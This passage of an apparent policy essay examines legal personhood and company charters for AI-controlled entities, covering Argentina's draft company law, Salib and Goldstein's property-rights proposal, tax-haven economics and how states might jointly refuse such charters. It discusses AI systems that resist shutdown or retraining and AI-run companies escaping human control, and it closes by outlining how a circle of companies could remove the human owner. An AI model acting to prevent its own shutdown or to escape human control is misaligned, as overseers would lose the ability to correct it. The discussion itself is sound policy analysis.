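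Brensing, an independent researcher, proposes building a similar structure from existing company law. The AI system runs an operating company that has a defined purpose, holds assets and makes contracts. A holding company, controlled by a natural person, owns the operating company and keeps formal liability, a veto and the authority to shut down the AI system. Brensing says a pilot with limited companies in the European Union is under development, and he names Cyprus, Malta and Ireland as places with flexible company law.

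He argues from precaution. Nobody can be sure whether advanced AI systems have interests that matter morally, and he considers wrongly excluding them a worse error than wrongly including them. But his structure does not depend on this argument, since companies have legal personality without being conscious, and a state can grant that status conditionally and withdraw it later.

Brakel fears that a firm could use the operating company to absorb blame. Brensing replies that the holding company remains liable and that the victim no longer has to trace a harm through a chain of developers and suppliers. But his account of this liability is not entirely consistent, because elsewhere he relies on courts to "pierce the corporate veil", which means holding owners responsible for a company's debts when they have misused its separate status. Courts do this only in exceptional cases. Victims are well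 protected if the holding company guarantees every debt, but they are little better off than the creditors of any other subsidiary if they must persuade a court to pierce the veil.

Human control may also weaken over time. Brensing criticises present law for holding people responsible for decisions they no longer make. The person in charge of the holding company could end up in the same position if the AI system works too fast or too obscurely for anyone to know when to use the veto.

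ECGI's *Personhood for AI Coming to a Jurisdiction Near You* suggests a narrower status, under which almost fully autonomous entities could be sued and buy insurance but might have no other rights. The insurance would pay the victims, so the entity would not need to accumulate property. That status would not help the trading agent, which needs to keep $10 million.

### Property rights as a way to keep the peace

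The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that property rights for AI would protect humans. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), they consider future systems that can pursue long-term plans and whose goals conflict with ours. Humans would want to switch such a system off or retrain it, and the system would have an incentive to prevent that. They model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does. Both sides therefore attack, although both would be better off at peace.

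Salib and Goldstein propose to change the payoffs by giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for injuries. A system with these rights can sell its work and keep the proceeds, and people can rely on its promises because a court will enforce them. Many small trades then give each side more to gain from the other's survival than from its destruction. A right not to be harmed, like the one some animals have, would do much less to change the payoffs because it creates no ongoing trade that benefits both sides.

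The argument depends on each side continuing to need the other. If AI systems could one day produce everything they wanted more cheaply than they could buy it from people, trade would no longer give them a reason to keep the peace. By then, property would have made them richer and harder to stop, which is what Harari fears. The argument also depends on the rights being dependable. A charter from one island offers a system little security if larger countries can ignore it and seize the system's servers, so the argument favours wide recognition more than competition between small hosts.

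Salib and Goldstein have also helped to design a company for AI agents. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) predicts that there will soon be billions of agents, which will merge, split and dissolve so fast that victims cannot tell which one harmed them. The proposed "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, would hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. AI systems would run it under human ownership. The A-corp would therefore offer much of the accountability that Milei promises without allowing companies to have no human shareholders, the most controversial feature of his proposal.

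### Suleyman and the Argentine critics

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, sided with Harari, saying that AI agents should have "no more rights or freedoms than a laptop computer" (quoted in Daily Maverick). According to The Next Web (2026), he also cited his own essay, which urges developers to resist any illusion that their systems are quasi-persons who deserve rights.

Milei treats legal personality as a practical device, as the law already does for companies. Suleyman's reply is effective against people who believe AI systems deserve rights for their own sake, which Milei does not claim. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, considers the practical case for AI personhood, based on accountability and efficiency, and the moral case, based on worth and autonomy, and finds that neither yet justifies it. Sidley is closer to Milei on the practical case. He writes that nobody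 can summon or fine an unnamed agent that drains a bank account, and he describes personhood as "a leash", but Milei's wish to leave AI unregulated alarms him.

In Argentina, Oscar Soria, co-founder of the think tank The Common Initiative, told Pessarini that the bill would create a laboratory of "artificial impunity". Pablo Serdán, a lawyer who specialises in AI and corporate power, explained how this could happen even if a company has registered a responsible human. That person can be held personally liable or prosecuted if they caused harm intentionally. But a prosecutor would have to prove a human intention behind an algorithm's decision, and the algorithm's workings may be too opaque to reconstruct. Maximiliano Firtman, an AI expert, called the bill a delusion because it does not specify Kargieman's safeguards.

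Some critics of the bill question who will benefit from it. The investor Peter Thiel, who has funded DAOs for years, met Milei during a stay in Buenos Aires in April and May and dined with Sturzenegger days before the bill went to Congress. Infobae reports that opposition politicians asked whether he had helped to write it. Soria calls the government's package "the Thiel laws". The timing explains the suspicion but does not show that Thiel had any part in drafting the bill.

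### Facts and values in dispute

Part of the dispute is about how AI systems will behave. *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas* (Ybarra, 2026) reports that Sturzenegger told the Senate in June that there was no reason to think non-human companies would be less safe. Milei is more careful and writes that "nobody knows for sure" whether such companies would take fewer risks than humans. Researchers could partly test this by having AI agents run simulated companies close to insolvency and recording how often the agents break the rules.

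Milei expects AI to make it easier to enter many markets, which should produce more and smaller companies, while Harari expects non-human corporations to become powerful enough to govern people. One AI system could run thousands of companies, so counting companies will not settle which prediction is right. The number of independent decision-makers would be a better measure of power, but a company register would not show it.

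Harari and Milei mostly agree on the facts about the Dutch East India Company but disagree about the lesson. The company burned Jayakarta, in present-day Indonesia, and built Batavia in its place as the capital of a territory it ruled for its shareholders. Harari warns that a country that grants personhood to AI could become an "AI-state" in the same way. Milei answers that the company got its army and treaty powers from the Dutch state, so the state was to blame. He fears governments more than companies, because governments hold a monopoly of power while companies have to compete. A legislature that shared Harari's fear of political influence could bar AI-run companies from funding campaigns and still let them own property.

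They also differ on what accountability is for. Milei would rather have a fund to claim against than no protection, and fully compensating every victim would solve most of the problem as he describes it. Harari and Soria also want a person to answer for serious wrongdoing, which insurance can't provide but Kargieman's committee might.

Neither Milei nor Harari settles whether hosting Sturzenegger's 50 million agents would be fair to other countries. The agents would trade with the whole world but pay tax in Argentina. Many of the people they harmed would live in countries that had no vote on the Argentine law, and some of those countries might have banned AI-run companies.

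## The case that national limits can hold

Two replies to LoPucki defend national limits but differ on how useful the island's charter is. The first is that a large economy can act alone, because the charter is of little use without the customers, banks, courts, land and computing capacity of bigger countries. The second is that companies will evade any single state's rules, so states must refuse them together. A government that believed the first could ignore a small host jurisdiction, but one that believed the second would have to stop the host or persuade it to join.

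### The earlier dispute about the internet

Lawyers had a similar argument about websites in the 1990s. Johnson and Post (1996), in *Law And Borders*, claimed that computer networks were destroying the link between where people are and which government can control them. Too many messages cross borders for any authority to check, and a determined user can make a connection appear to come from another country. They thought banking and securities regulators would probably fail to impose local rules on a global market. They also doubted that such rules were legitimate, because if Minnesota may regulate a foreign gambling site that its residents can open, Singapore or Iraq may regulate American sites for the same reason.

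Goldsmith, in *Against Cyberanarchy*, replied that online transactions still involve people in real places. He conceded that a state can enforce its laws only against those who are in its territory or own assets there, those it can extradite, and those against whom a foreign court will enforce its judgments. An offshore business may fall into none of these groups. But the state can still punish residents who deal with that business and make local internet providers block it. Goldsmith thinks these measures are enough if they make evasion sufficiently difficult or risky, even though some people will still evade the rules.

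Goldsmith and Wu's *Who Controls the Internet?* (2006) applied the argument to the internet's first decades. Gannon's review, *The Middle Lane on the Information Superhighway*, describes the book's emphasis on the intermediaries between a website and its users, such as telephone and credit card companies. Governments find these firms easier to regulate than the people at either end.

The book opens with a French lawsuit over auctions of Nazi memorabilia on Yahoo's website. Yahoo at first ignored the case, claiming that it could not know where its visitors were. The court ruled against Yahoo after the plaintiffs proved that new software could locate visitors, and Yahoo removed the auctions from all its servers. Yahoo had offices in France and sold advertising aimed at French users, so it had assets and revenue at risk there. An AI-controlled entity would have no executives for a French court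 to threaten, but a court could still freeze its local bank account or stop local customers from paying it.

### HavenCo's missing customers

The closest precedent for the island's charter is HavenCo, a company that installed servers in 2000 on a wartime anti-aircraft platform seven miles off the British coast. The family that occupied the platform claimed it was a sovereign state, the Principality of Sealand. HavenCo offered to store data that other countries prohibited. Goldsmith and Wu attribute HavenCo's failure to governments' power over intermediaries, especially banks.

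Grimmelmann (2012), in *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law*, finds this account correct but incomplete. Gambling companies that approached HavenCo had to incorporate in a country before they could take payments there, and they then usually rented servers there too. Ryan Lackey, one of HavenCo's founders, concluded that "Sovereignty alone has little value without commercial support from banks, etc." But HavenCo also charged about ten times as much as comparable services on land, and few customers wanted what it sold, since most were better off obeying the law or breaking it without paying for a haven. The episode is therefore good evidence that a haven needs banks, but weaker evidence that governments can suppress one, because HavenCo would probably have failed anyway.

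Grimmelmann argues that HavenCo failed because it had too little law. It had no reliable court to protect it from Sealand's rulers, who allegedly nationalised the company when the business faltered. The trading agent's $10 million would face the same risk on an island with weak courts. A recognised state with an independent judiciary would be a much better host than Sealand.

Grimmelmann also cites an American case about Ponzi-scheme operators who had put money in an offshore trust. The trust's terms removed them as trustees if a court ordered them to bring the money back. The court found that they had kept control and held them in contempt. A court could do the same to a developer who could still command the trading agent. But if the developer has really given up control, threatening the developer will not bring back the money.

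### Customers stay, but companies can leave

Bradford (2014) explains in *Exporting Standards* why companies around the world follow European Union rules in areas such as chemicals and privacy. A jurisdiction can export its rules if it has a large market, regulators who can enforce them and a preference for strict standards. The rules must also apply to something that cannot easily leave, and companies must find it impractical to keep different standards for different markets.

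Consumers cannot easily leave, so a manufacturer has to follow European rules or give up its European customers. Bradford contrasts consumers with corporations and shipping companies, which can much more easily change where they incorporate or which flag their ships fly. A state that wants to limit AI asset ownership therefore gains little from restricting the companies it charters. It could do more by setting conditions on foreign companies that trade within its borders, much as countries inspect foreign ships in their ports. For example, it could forbid any company to sell to its consumers unless a named human has the power to overrule the company's software.

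That rule would work only on companies that need to sell to the state's consumers. Bradford found that European rules on recycling cars had little effect on American manufacturers, which sold almost no cars in Europe, while Japanese and Korean manufacturers adapted. The trading agent is more like the American manufacturers because it can make money without selling anything to consumers.

The rule also would not necessarily spread abroad. In December 1995, as Goldsmith recounts, Bavaria threatened to prosecute the internet provider CompuServe over online discussion groups that broke German pornography law. CompuServe lacked the technology to block the groups only in Germany, so it blocked them worldwide. An AI-controlled entity could more easily treat countries differently. It could form a European subsidiary with a human director and leave the AI system in sole charge everywhere else. Europe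 would then have protected its own consumers without changing who owned the entity's other assets.

Europe may also be too divided to set the rule. Bradford notes that member states have kept control of corporate taxation and disagree about it. Company law could cause the same difficulty, since Brensing is already looking to Cyprus, Malta and Ireland for flexible rules. In a later interview, *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford (2021) expects the Union to rely on cooperation where market pressure does not reach, but she considers treaties hard to agree on and enforce.

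### The case for refusing together

Goldsmith and Wu write, in a passage Gannon quotes, that "government controls need not be perfect to be effective". Whether imperfect control is enough depends on what the state wants to prevent. A few companies that escape its rules may do limited harm if the state wants fraud victims to have someone to sue. But even a few may be too many if it fears, as Harari and LoPucki do, that companies without humans could escape human control altogether.

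Harari also expects AI corporations to become experts in regulatory arbitrage, according to La Nación (2026). Differences between national laws would then help the companies they were meant to stop. Harari has called for a global ban, according to Future of Citizenship, a blog about legal personhood, which comments that such bans are hard.

Brakel adds that one AI system could be copied into millions of nearly identical ones overnight, with essentially the same interests. If each copy could obtain a charter, a single permissive registry might undermine every other country's ban. But his essay does not propose a treaty.

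A treaty that only banned AI personhood would have the same gap as the American state laws, because the island could still charter an ordinary company that an AI system runs. The Tax Justice Network, which campaigns against tax havens, focuses on the company itself. The usual test for a beneficial owner covers only ownership and control. If a man sets up two companies that own each other, investigators can still identify him because he manages the bank accounts and makes the decisions. But they may find no person who meets the test if an AI system makes the decisions with real autonomy.

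The network would therefore also count as a beneficial owner any human who benefits from the company, for example by receiving dividends. Colombia's definition already includes benefits. The network suggests such a person could be liable for harm the company causes. The broader definition would cover most companies that use AI to enrich their founders, but not the developer's plan, in which the agent keeps all the profits.

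Andres Knobel, a researcher at the network, answers that case in *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (ACAMS Today, 2025). He warns that tax havens in need of money may let AI agents create companies, and proposes that every company have at least one liable human. Countries could require that person to live in the country and prove their identity at a police station or bank. Officials would repeat the check whenever the company changed owners, because an agent could otherwise buy a ready-made company. The rule would also apply to LoPucki's dyad, in which two companies own each other.

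Knobel would suspend online company formation until officials can reliably recognise AI-generated video. European law would have to change, because it requires member states to offer online formation at least for private limited companies.

A nominee with no savings could still take the role and let the agent act unchecked. Knobel suggests that a licensed professional, who would have a licence to lose, confirm that a human is present. But the professional would be confirming who the person is, not whether they can control the agent. A host jurisdiction could also refuse to adopt the rule. Knobel wants international organisations, at a minimum, to prevent countries from letting AI agents create and run companies alone, but he does not explain how.

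### What the company needs from other countries

The table applies the two positions to five things the island company might want to do. It assumes that large economies have an agreement and that the island has not joined it.

| Activity | What the company needs | What one large economy can do alone | What an agreement would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding crypto tokens | A password and an internet connection | Very little, unless a local firm issued the tokens and can freeze them | Fewer exchanges that will turn tokens into ordinary money |
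| Renting servers | A provider that will accept its payments | Make providers within its reach identify their customers | The same checks at most large providers |
| Buying shares | A broker and, for direct ownership, an entry in the share register | Control local brokers and the registers of local companies | The same controls in other large stock markets |
| Owning land | An entry in a land registry, or another form of title that courts respect | Refuse title to land on its own territory | The same refusal in other member countries |
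| Suing a debtor | A court with power over the debtor or the debtor's assets | Close its own courts to the company | Fewer places to sue a debtor who has assets abroad |

A state acting alone has the most power over land and lawsuits, because it runs the registries and courts, and the least over tokens. But the agent can hold tokens without a charter. A charter would mainly let it sue a thief, and for that it would need a court where the thief or the tokens can be found. The best argument for acting alone is therefore that a charter helps the agent most with the activities that other countries can most easily obstruct.

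Servers are harder to control. HavenCo's founders recognised that a criminal could rent a server with a stolen credit card, and Grimmelmann observes that criminal groups have since used networks of hijacked personal computers. Large economies have more influence over an agent that needs specialised chips or a commercial AI model than over one that can run on a few ordinary machines. Governments can also build infrastructure that avoids another country's controls. *Infrastructural power* (Ortiz Freuler, 2025) lists six strategies states use to gain control of internet infrastructure, including new network connections that bypass existing ones.

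The company could also work around some refusals. If it could not sue, it could demand payment in advance, or sell its unpaid debts at a discount to a collector who could sue. If it could not own land directly, it could form a local company to buy the land, so the registry would need to check who controlled the buyer. Closing the courts to the company would also harm the limiting state, because local debtors could keep money they owe. The state could reduce the harm to its residents by still letting them sue the company.

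All these controls depend on someone noticing that an AI system is in charge. A broker or land registry may see only a foreign company with a human director. Knobel thinks companies without humans may already exist undetected, and the network's 2025 survey of more than 140 jurisdictions found only a few with public registers of beneficial owners. An agreement could help by requiring countries to share their registry data, which no single state can do alone.

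### The facts that would decide between the positions

Whether any country will host such companies matters most to LoPucki, who predicts that one will, and to those who want countries to refuse jointly. Argentina's bill shows that one government is interested, but a host must also pass a law, charter the companies and keep chartering them when other countries object. If every government decided that the fees and taxes were not worth the trouble, national limits would hold without an agreement. Those who favor acting alone do not need a prediction about hosts, because they assume that a foreign charter has little value anyway.

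The company can do more of the activities in the table if countries other than the one that chartered it accept it as a legal person. It can then sue and own land abroad like any other foreign company. Without that recognition, it may be left with tokens, rented servers and whatever it can buy on the island. Milei needs other countries to recognize the companies because he wants them to sell to the whole world. Salib and Goldstein need this recognition too, because their argument for peace requires rights that AI systems can rely on.

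If hosts appear and their charters are accepted abroad, much depends on whether other countries can change a host's behaviour. They could cut off its banks or refuse its companies, and the host might then require a human in every company. But the companies might instead move their registration to another host. The movement of an activity to an uncovered jurisdiction when another tightens its rules is known as displacement, and LoPucki expects it to continue until almost every country has joined the common refusal. Supporters of a common refusal need to show that pressure can close hosts faster than new ones open, or that the remaining hosts would be too poor, unstable or isolated for an AI-controlled entity to trust with its money.

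## Why a state would sell this status, and what holds it back

More states will charter AI-controlled entities if doing so is profitable. A state that charters a company collects a fee and usually an annual tax, and the paperwork costs it very little. The company can then do all its business in other countries, so any victims will mostly live there.

Suppose, for illustration, that a host charges each AI-controlled entity $300 a year and the average entity causes $10,000 a year of uncompensated harm. If that harm falls evenly on the world's eight billion people, an island of 50,000 would bear about six cents of it and keep the $300. Argentina, with some 46 million people, would bear less than $60 and still profit. The United States would bear more than $400, which exceeds the fee. In practice, a fraudulent company would pick victims who have money, so rich countries would bear more than their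 share by population.

### Parasitic havens

Slemrod and Wilson (2009), in *Tax competition with parasitic tax havens*, modelled a similar imbalance in taxation. In their model, havens profit at the expense of other countries' tax revenue, and those countries use up resources trying to stop the loss. The smaller countries choose to become havens because they have little tax revenue of their own to lose and can earn a lot from foreigners relative to their size, while a large country would put its own tax revenue at risk.

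An island with no AI industry likewise gives up almost nothing at home by chartering AI-controlled entities. Argentina would risk more, because its existing firms might reorganise as automated companies to get a lower tax rate or shed liability, and the treasury would then lose revenue.

Slemrod and Wilson find that eliminating tax havens, fully or partly, makes non-haven countries better off. They also find that abolishing a few of the larger havens can benefit all countries, including the remaining havens. A host that profits when its rivals close has a reason to hold out, which complicates efforts to close hosts.

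### Closing hosts one at a time

*Fighting Multiple Tax Havens* (Elsayyad and Konrad, 2010) models a high-tax country that offers two havens money to close. Any haven that stays open then sets a fee for hiding foreigners' capital. Some investors will use only one of the havens, perhaps because they know its language or legal code, while others go wherever the fee is lower. Nobody pays a fee higher than the tax it saves.

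The same mechanism can apply to company charters. In an invented example, hosts A and B each have 10,000 companies that will register nowhere else, and another 40,000 companies will choose the cheaper host. No company will pay more than $1,000 a year.

While both hosts are open, either can charge the full $1,000, serve only its loyal companies and earn $10 million. It could try to win the other 40,000 with a lower fee, but its rival would undercut it, and each would still earn $10 million on average. If A closes, B can charge $1,000 to its own 10,000 companies and to the 40,000 that now have nowhere else to go, and earn $50 million.

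| Method | Annual payment to A | Annual payment to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both close at once | $10 million | $10 million | $20 million |
| A closes first, then B | $10 million | $50 million | $60 million |

The cheaper method works because neither host gets anything unless both accept, so neither can hope to be the last one open. Each might still refuse because it expects the other to. Elsayyad and Konrad suggest breaking this deadlock with a small payment to a host that accepts alone.

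If the hosts have to close in sequence, the order affects the total cost. Suppose A had 20,000 loyal companies and B still had 10,000. Buying out A first would cost $70 million a year, while buying out B first would cost about $77 million. Elsayyad and Konrad therefore recommend starting with the strongest haven. They observe that rich countries had instead signed information-exchange agreements mainly with small tax havens.

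Closing both hosts at once saves a larger share of the cost when companies are less loyal. If no companies were loyal, the price war would leave both hosts with nothing, so in theory they would close together without payment, while closing them one by one would still cost $40 million. AI-controlled entities are probably closer to this extreme than human investors are. An agent has no home language, and its company can often convert to another country's law by filing papers, though it may still prefer a host whose courts it can rely on.

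Elsayyad and Konrad assume payments mainly to keep the analysis simple. Limiting states would be more likely to threaten hosts than to pay them, but the arithmetic is similar. A threat that would cost B $10 million a year is enough to close it while A is open, but far too weak once A has closed. The model, which has only two havens and no newcomers, also leaves out the risk that other states might set up as hosts in order to be bought out. A newcomer would push fees back down, but the limiting states would then have another host to close.

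One of their conclusions applies less well to AI. They find that the high-tax country never gains from closing just one of the two havens, partly because its residents then pay higher fees to the other. But a state that wants fewer AI-controlled entities might welcome higher fees, since they would deter some founders from buying a charter.

### Why the havens are mostly well governed

Small size is not enough to make a country a tax haven, or there would be many more of them. Dharmapala and Hines (2009), in *Which countries become tax havens?*, put the number at roughly 40, or about 15% of countries. To find what set havens apart, they modelled the probability that each of 208 countries and territories was one. Their governance measure averaged scores for political voice, stability, effective government, the rule of law and control of corruption. They left out a sixth score, regulatory quality,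 because it partly reflected tax policy and could have produced the result by itself.

Havens scored an average of 0.73 for governance and other countries −0.13, on a scale where the world average is zero and most countries fall between −2.5 and 2.5. The difference remained after Dharmapala and Hines controlled for income, population, region, distance from major sources of capital and UN membership. For a typical country with fewer than a million people, improving governance from Brazil's level to Portugal's was associated with an increase in the probability of being a haven from 26% to 61%.

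That last estimate comes from only 56 small countries and is of borderline statistical significance. The relationship across all 208 has stronger statistical support. But the study cannot establish whether good government leads countries to become havens or the other way round, because nearly all the havens had been havens since at least the early 1980s, before good data on governance existed.

Dharmapala and Hines favour the first explanation and support it with figures on American firms' investments. In the better-governed half of a sample of 55 countries, a tax rate one percentage point lower was associated with about 6% more American-owned assets. In the other half, lower taxes made no measurable difference. A badly governed country may therefore have little to gain from becoming a haven, because investors do not trust it with their money.

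Given HavenCo's experience with Sealand's rulers, the trading agent would be just as careful about where it kept its $10 million. An agent that only needs a name on an invoice for a week would care much less. Dharmapala and Hines cite work by Slemrod that found no link between governance and whether a country was accused of facilitating money laundering, so the states that host criminal agents might look quite different from those that host rich ones.

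### What comparable sales earn

Delaware shows how much a state can earn from a large charter business. The Delaware Division of Corporations' *Annual Report Statistics* put the division's revenue at $2.05 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, or roughly $2,000 per state resident. The division had 2.29 million registered entities by the end of the calendar year. Taxes and fees on companies usually supply 25% to 30% of the state's general fund, according to Spotlight Delaware's *Civics 101 Special Series*.

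Most of this money comes from corporations, which paid $1.32 billion in 2025, or about $3,100 each. LLCs, partnerships and other entities paid $522 million, or only $280 each. An AI-controlled entity would probably belong to the cheaper group because LLC law suits it better. If each of the 50 million agents that Sturzenegger hopes to attract had its own company and paid $280 a year, Argentina would collect $14 billion. But it would need about 22 times as many entities as Delaware has built up in more than a century.

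Anguilla, a British Caribbean territory of roughly 16,000 people, sells something simpler. Technology companies around the world pay to use its internet country code, .ai. Anguilla Focus' *ai domain surge brings EC$230m windfall to Anguilla in 2025* gives the income as 87 million Eastern Caribbean dollars in 2023, 104 million in 2024 and 230 million (about US$85 million) in 2025. Income had already reached 197 million in the first half of 2026, according to Anguilla Focus' *ai revenue on course to surpass 2025 after half-year total hits EC$196.8m* (2026).

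Forecasts in the Government of Anguilla's *2026 Budget Address* (2025) imply that domain names supplied about 41% of the government's recurrent revenue in 2025. The government had planned for an EC$20 million deficit that year but instead expected an EC$127 million surplus, which the premier credited mainly to domain names and lower-than-planned capital spending. Domain income from January to June 2026 was about half of the EC$398 million that the Government of Anguilla (2026) had budgeted for the whole year's running costs.

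At $280 a company, a host would need about 300,000 AI-controlled entities to match Anguilla's domain income in 2025. That is conceivable, since it is an eighth of Delaware's register. But while only Anguilla can sell .ai names, any state can offer a charter, so competition could drive the fee well below $280. Other governments would also have more reason to object to AI-controlled companies than to domain names.

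### Delaware, Texas and Nevada

Delaware has recently had to defend its incorporation business. In January 2024 one of its judges cancelled Elon Musk's pay package at Tesla, then worth about $56 billion, and that June Tesla's shareholders voted to move the company's charter to Texas. Dropbox moved its charter to Nevada the following year. In May 2025 Texas made it harder for small shareholders of listed companies to sue directors on the company's behalf.

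By then Delaware had changed its own law. Senate Bill 21, from March 2025, protects certain transactions from lawsuits if directors or shareholders approve them through set procedures, and it limits shareholders' access to company records. The secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, later told the state's revenue forecasters that the bill and some marketing had "really helped to settle everyone's potential anxiety or unease about Delaware" (Spotlight Delaware, 2026).

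Delaware's register does not suggest that companies are leaving en masse. New formations rose 15% in 2025, to 334,461, and the number of corporations grew by 24,000, or 6%. The Division of Corporations also reports that nearly 70% of companies that went public in the United States that year were chartered in Delaware. But Patibanda-Sanchez has an obvious interest in saying that the bill worked, and its effect cannot be distinguished in these figures from a general increase in business formation.

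They also give little information about large companies. Delaware caps a corporation's annual tax at $200,000, or $250,000 for the largest, as WHYY's *Delaware Gov. Meyer touts incorporation growth, but hasn't released tax revenue data* explains. If a hundred of the largest companies left, the state would lose at most $25 million, about 1% of its revenue from entities. Replacing the revenue from one of them would take nearly 900 entities paying the LLC-type average.

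This helps explain why more registrations have not brought in much more money. WHYY's *Delaware officials present updated corporate franchise numbers for the first time* reported that corporate tax revenue was up only 1% from fiscal 2025, while forecasters expected revenue from LLCs to rise 10%. They projected no growth in overall revenue from this source in fiscal 2027 or 2028.

The episode supports LoPucki's view that legislatures protect their charter business. Delaware relaxed its law about nine months after Tesla's vote, although the departures had cost it very little. The episode is weaker evidence for his view that companies will move as soon as a state becomes stricter. Most large companies stayed in Delaware, probably because they value its experienced courts and predictable law. Moving a listed company also usually requires a shareholder vote. An AI-controlled entity with no shareholders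 could leave much more easily.

### Banks, blacklists and patrons

A small host depends on foreign banks. To send or receive dollars, a local bank normally needs a correspondent bank, which holds an account for it and makes payments on its behalf. A correspondent earns little from a small country's bank and could face large fines if it handles criminal money, so it may close the account at the first sign of trouble.

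The Marshall Islands, a Pacific state that uses the US dollar, passed a law in 2018 to issue a digital currency, the SOV, as legal tender alongside the dollar. The country's only domestic commercial bank was already at risk of losing its last US correspondent bank. The International Monetary Fund warned that the SOV could increase that risk and disrupt the foreign aid on which the country relied, and urged the government to reconsider. By 2025 the government still had not put the currency into circulation. The warning was probably not the only reason, since the project also had to find investors and satisfy regulators abroad.

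The United States could put more direct pressure on the Marshall Islands, which it provides with defence and large grants under the Compact of Free Association. The IMF's *Republic of Marshall Islands* (2025) describes the country as small, fragile and remote, and treats the Compact's recent renewal as a window of opportunity. A government in that position would think hard before chartering companies that Washington wanted to stop.

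But a patron does not always object, or object strongly enough to stop the state. Dharmapala and Hines list the Marshall Islands as one of only five havens that had not promised by 2004 to share tax information with other countries. The country also registers many foreign-owned ships, and it has since passed a law that lets DAOs register as companies. Unlike these, the SOV threatened the only bank through which ordinary islanders received money from abroad.

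Malta had more to lose from a bad reputation. In July 2018 its parliament passed three laws to attract blockchain businesses, one of which set up an authority to certify their software. Binance, one of the largest crypto exchanges, announced plans to move there, but in February 2020 Malta's financial regulator said it had not authorised the company. In June 2021 the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, put Malta on its "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring. Banks elsewhere often run extra checks on payments to and from listed countries. Malta came off the list a year later, after reforms.

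The task force wanted Malta to keep accurate records of beneficial owners and to make better use of financial intelligence against tax evasion. The blockchain laws were not the stated reason for the listing. The demand for accurate ownership records matters for AI-controlled entities because a host that chartered thousands of companies with no beneficial owner could be listed under rules that never mention AI. The host could try to avoid listing by requiring a nominee and recording that person's name, which would satisfy a careless inspector.

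### The likeliest host

The evidence from tax havens suggests that the most likely seller is a small place with dependable courts that already earns much of its income from registrations. Such a place would also have the most to lose if banks or larger governments turned against it, so it would be more likely to leave its general company law permissive, and not ask who makes a company's decisions, than to announce that AI systems may own property. The Cayman Islands, where LoPucki's survey found that an LLC needed no human, fit this description, although Britain could intervene there as it could in Anguilla.

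Argentina is far larger than the typical haven, and its bill owes more to Milei's convictions than to a need for registration fees. Its size would give it some protection from foreign pressure, but a later president could repeal the law, which would matter to founders who want an agent to keep its money for decades. A poor and unstable state might sell charters with fewer scruples than Argentina or a typical haven, but mostly to customers who did not plan to keep much money there.

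Delaware may be a better candidate than any island. It has about a million people, depends heavily on company fees, and has courts that businesses trust. Its banks can handle dollars without a foreign correspondent. It has already chartered LoPucki's corporation without a human director. Congress could overrule Delaware, but the federal government showed little interest in policing American companies when the Treasury exempted them from ownership reporting in 2025.

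## What existing and proposed company laws allow

Argentina's bill would not let an AI system own anything, and the automated company it is known for would still need a human administrator. Some laws already in force require less. Wyoming, Vermont, the Marshall Islands and the Cayman Islands charter entities that software can largely run, and one type of Cayman entity can legally have no owner. None of these laws makes an AI system a legal person. They differ in how many people the trading agent's company would need and how much power those people would have over its $10 million.

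### Argentina's automated company

The Argentine executive's *Ley General de Sociedades*, a 277-article draft dated May 28, 2026, would replace the companies act of 1972. Article 14 defines an automated company as one that pursues its business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees or other human staff for its ordinary operation. The company would have to declare this in its bylaws and include the word "Automatizada" in its name. It would be liable with its own assets for any harm its systems cause to third parties.

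A company of any type can belong to this category, and article 14 gives it no rights beyond the legal personality that every registered company has under the draft. The definition depends on who does the work, so a company that employed one technician might not qualify even if an AI system made every strategic decision. The worry about AI-run companies concerns who makes those decisions. Diego Duprat, a law professor who helped write the bill, said that automated companies already exist in some forms and gave supermarkets without cashiers as an example, according to a Reuters analysis that CNA carried in July 2026.

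The human requirement comes from the general rules on management. Article 88 puts one or more "human or legal persons" in charge of a company. If the administrator is itself a company, article 92 requires it to appoint one human to do the job permanently and makes it jointly liable for what that human does. A company with a single administrator and no supervisory body must also name a substitute. These articles support what lawyers told Reuters, that an automated company would need a human administrator. Lawrence Cunningham, who directs a corporate governance centre at the University of Delaware, thought it would be "too wild a first step" to do without human agency entirely.

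Article 102 lets administrators use AI to make and carry out decisions. They must still configure the system and supervise its results, and using it does not reduce their liability. But they are liable only for negligence or intent under article 101, which also protects informed business decisions made in good faith. An administrator who watched the trading agent carefully and still missed a fraud might owe nothing. If customers lost more than the company's $10 million, they would have to prove the administrator was at fault to recover the rest.

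Claimants might also pursue the developer. Article 3 of the draft lets a court disregard a company's separate personality when someone uses it to break the law or defeat other people's rights, and the claimant does not have to prove fraudulent intent. The court can then hold the company's members or controllers liable, although the draft requires judges to apply this power narrowly. Article 101 treats anyone who habitually manages a company without an appointment as an administrator. That would cover a developer who kept directing the agent, but probably not one who had really left.

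The simplified share company, or SAS, would suit the developer best. The registry would have to register it within 24 hours, and its bylaws could waive some of the administrators' duties to the company, though a defrauded customer could still sue the administrator. The developer could also choose foreign law for the company's internal affairs, as Milei promised, but article 141 excludes representation, liability to outsiders and dissolution from that choice. A company whose bylaws chose Cayman law would therefore still need a human to sign for it.

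### Could a circle of companies remove the human?

Article 1 requires one or more persons to form a company and contribute to it. The agent is not a person, so it cannot be a founder or member. Companies can fill these roles, and article 24 expressly allows one single-member company to be a member of another. The developer could put several companies between themselves and the agent, but a human would still own the company at the top. That owner would not have to take any of the profits, because article 1 lets the bylaws direct them to any purpose.

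A nominee who held the shares for the agent could become personally liable for the company's debts. Article 20 bans hidden partners, apparent partners and people who lend their names to others, and Article 21 makes them liable without limit for what the company cannot pay. A court might decide that these rules do not cover someone who holds shares for software, since the hidden partner is usually a person, but few nominees would want to take that chance with a company whose debts could exceed its assets. The ban applies only to owners, so hiring a compliant administrator remains possible.

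A circle would remove the human owner in three steps:

1. The developer forms company A and gives it the agent and the $10 million.
2. A forms company B and becomes its only member.
3. The developer transfers all the shares in A to B.

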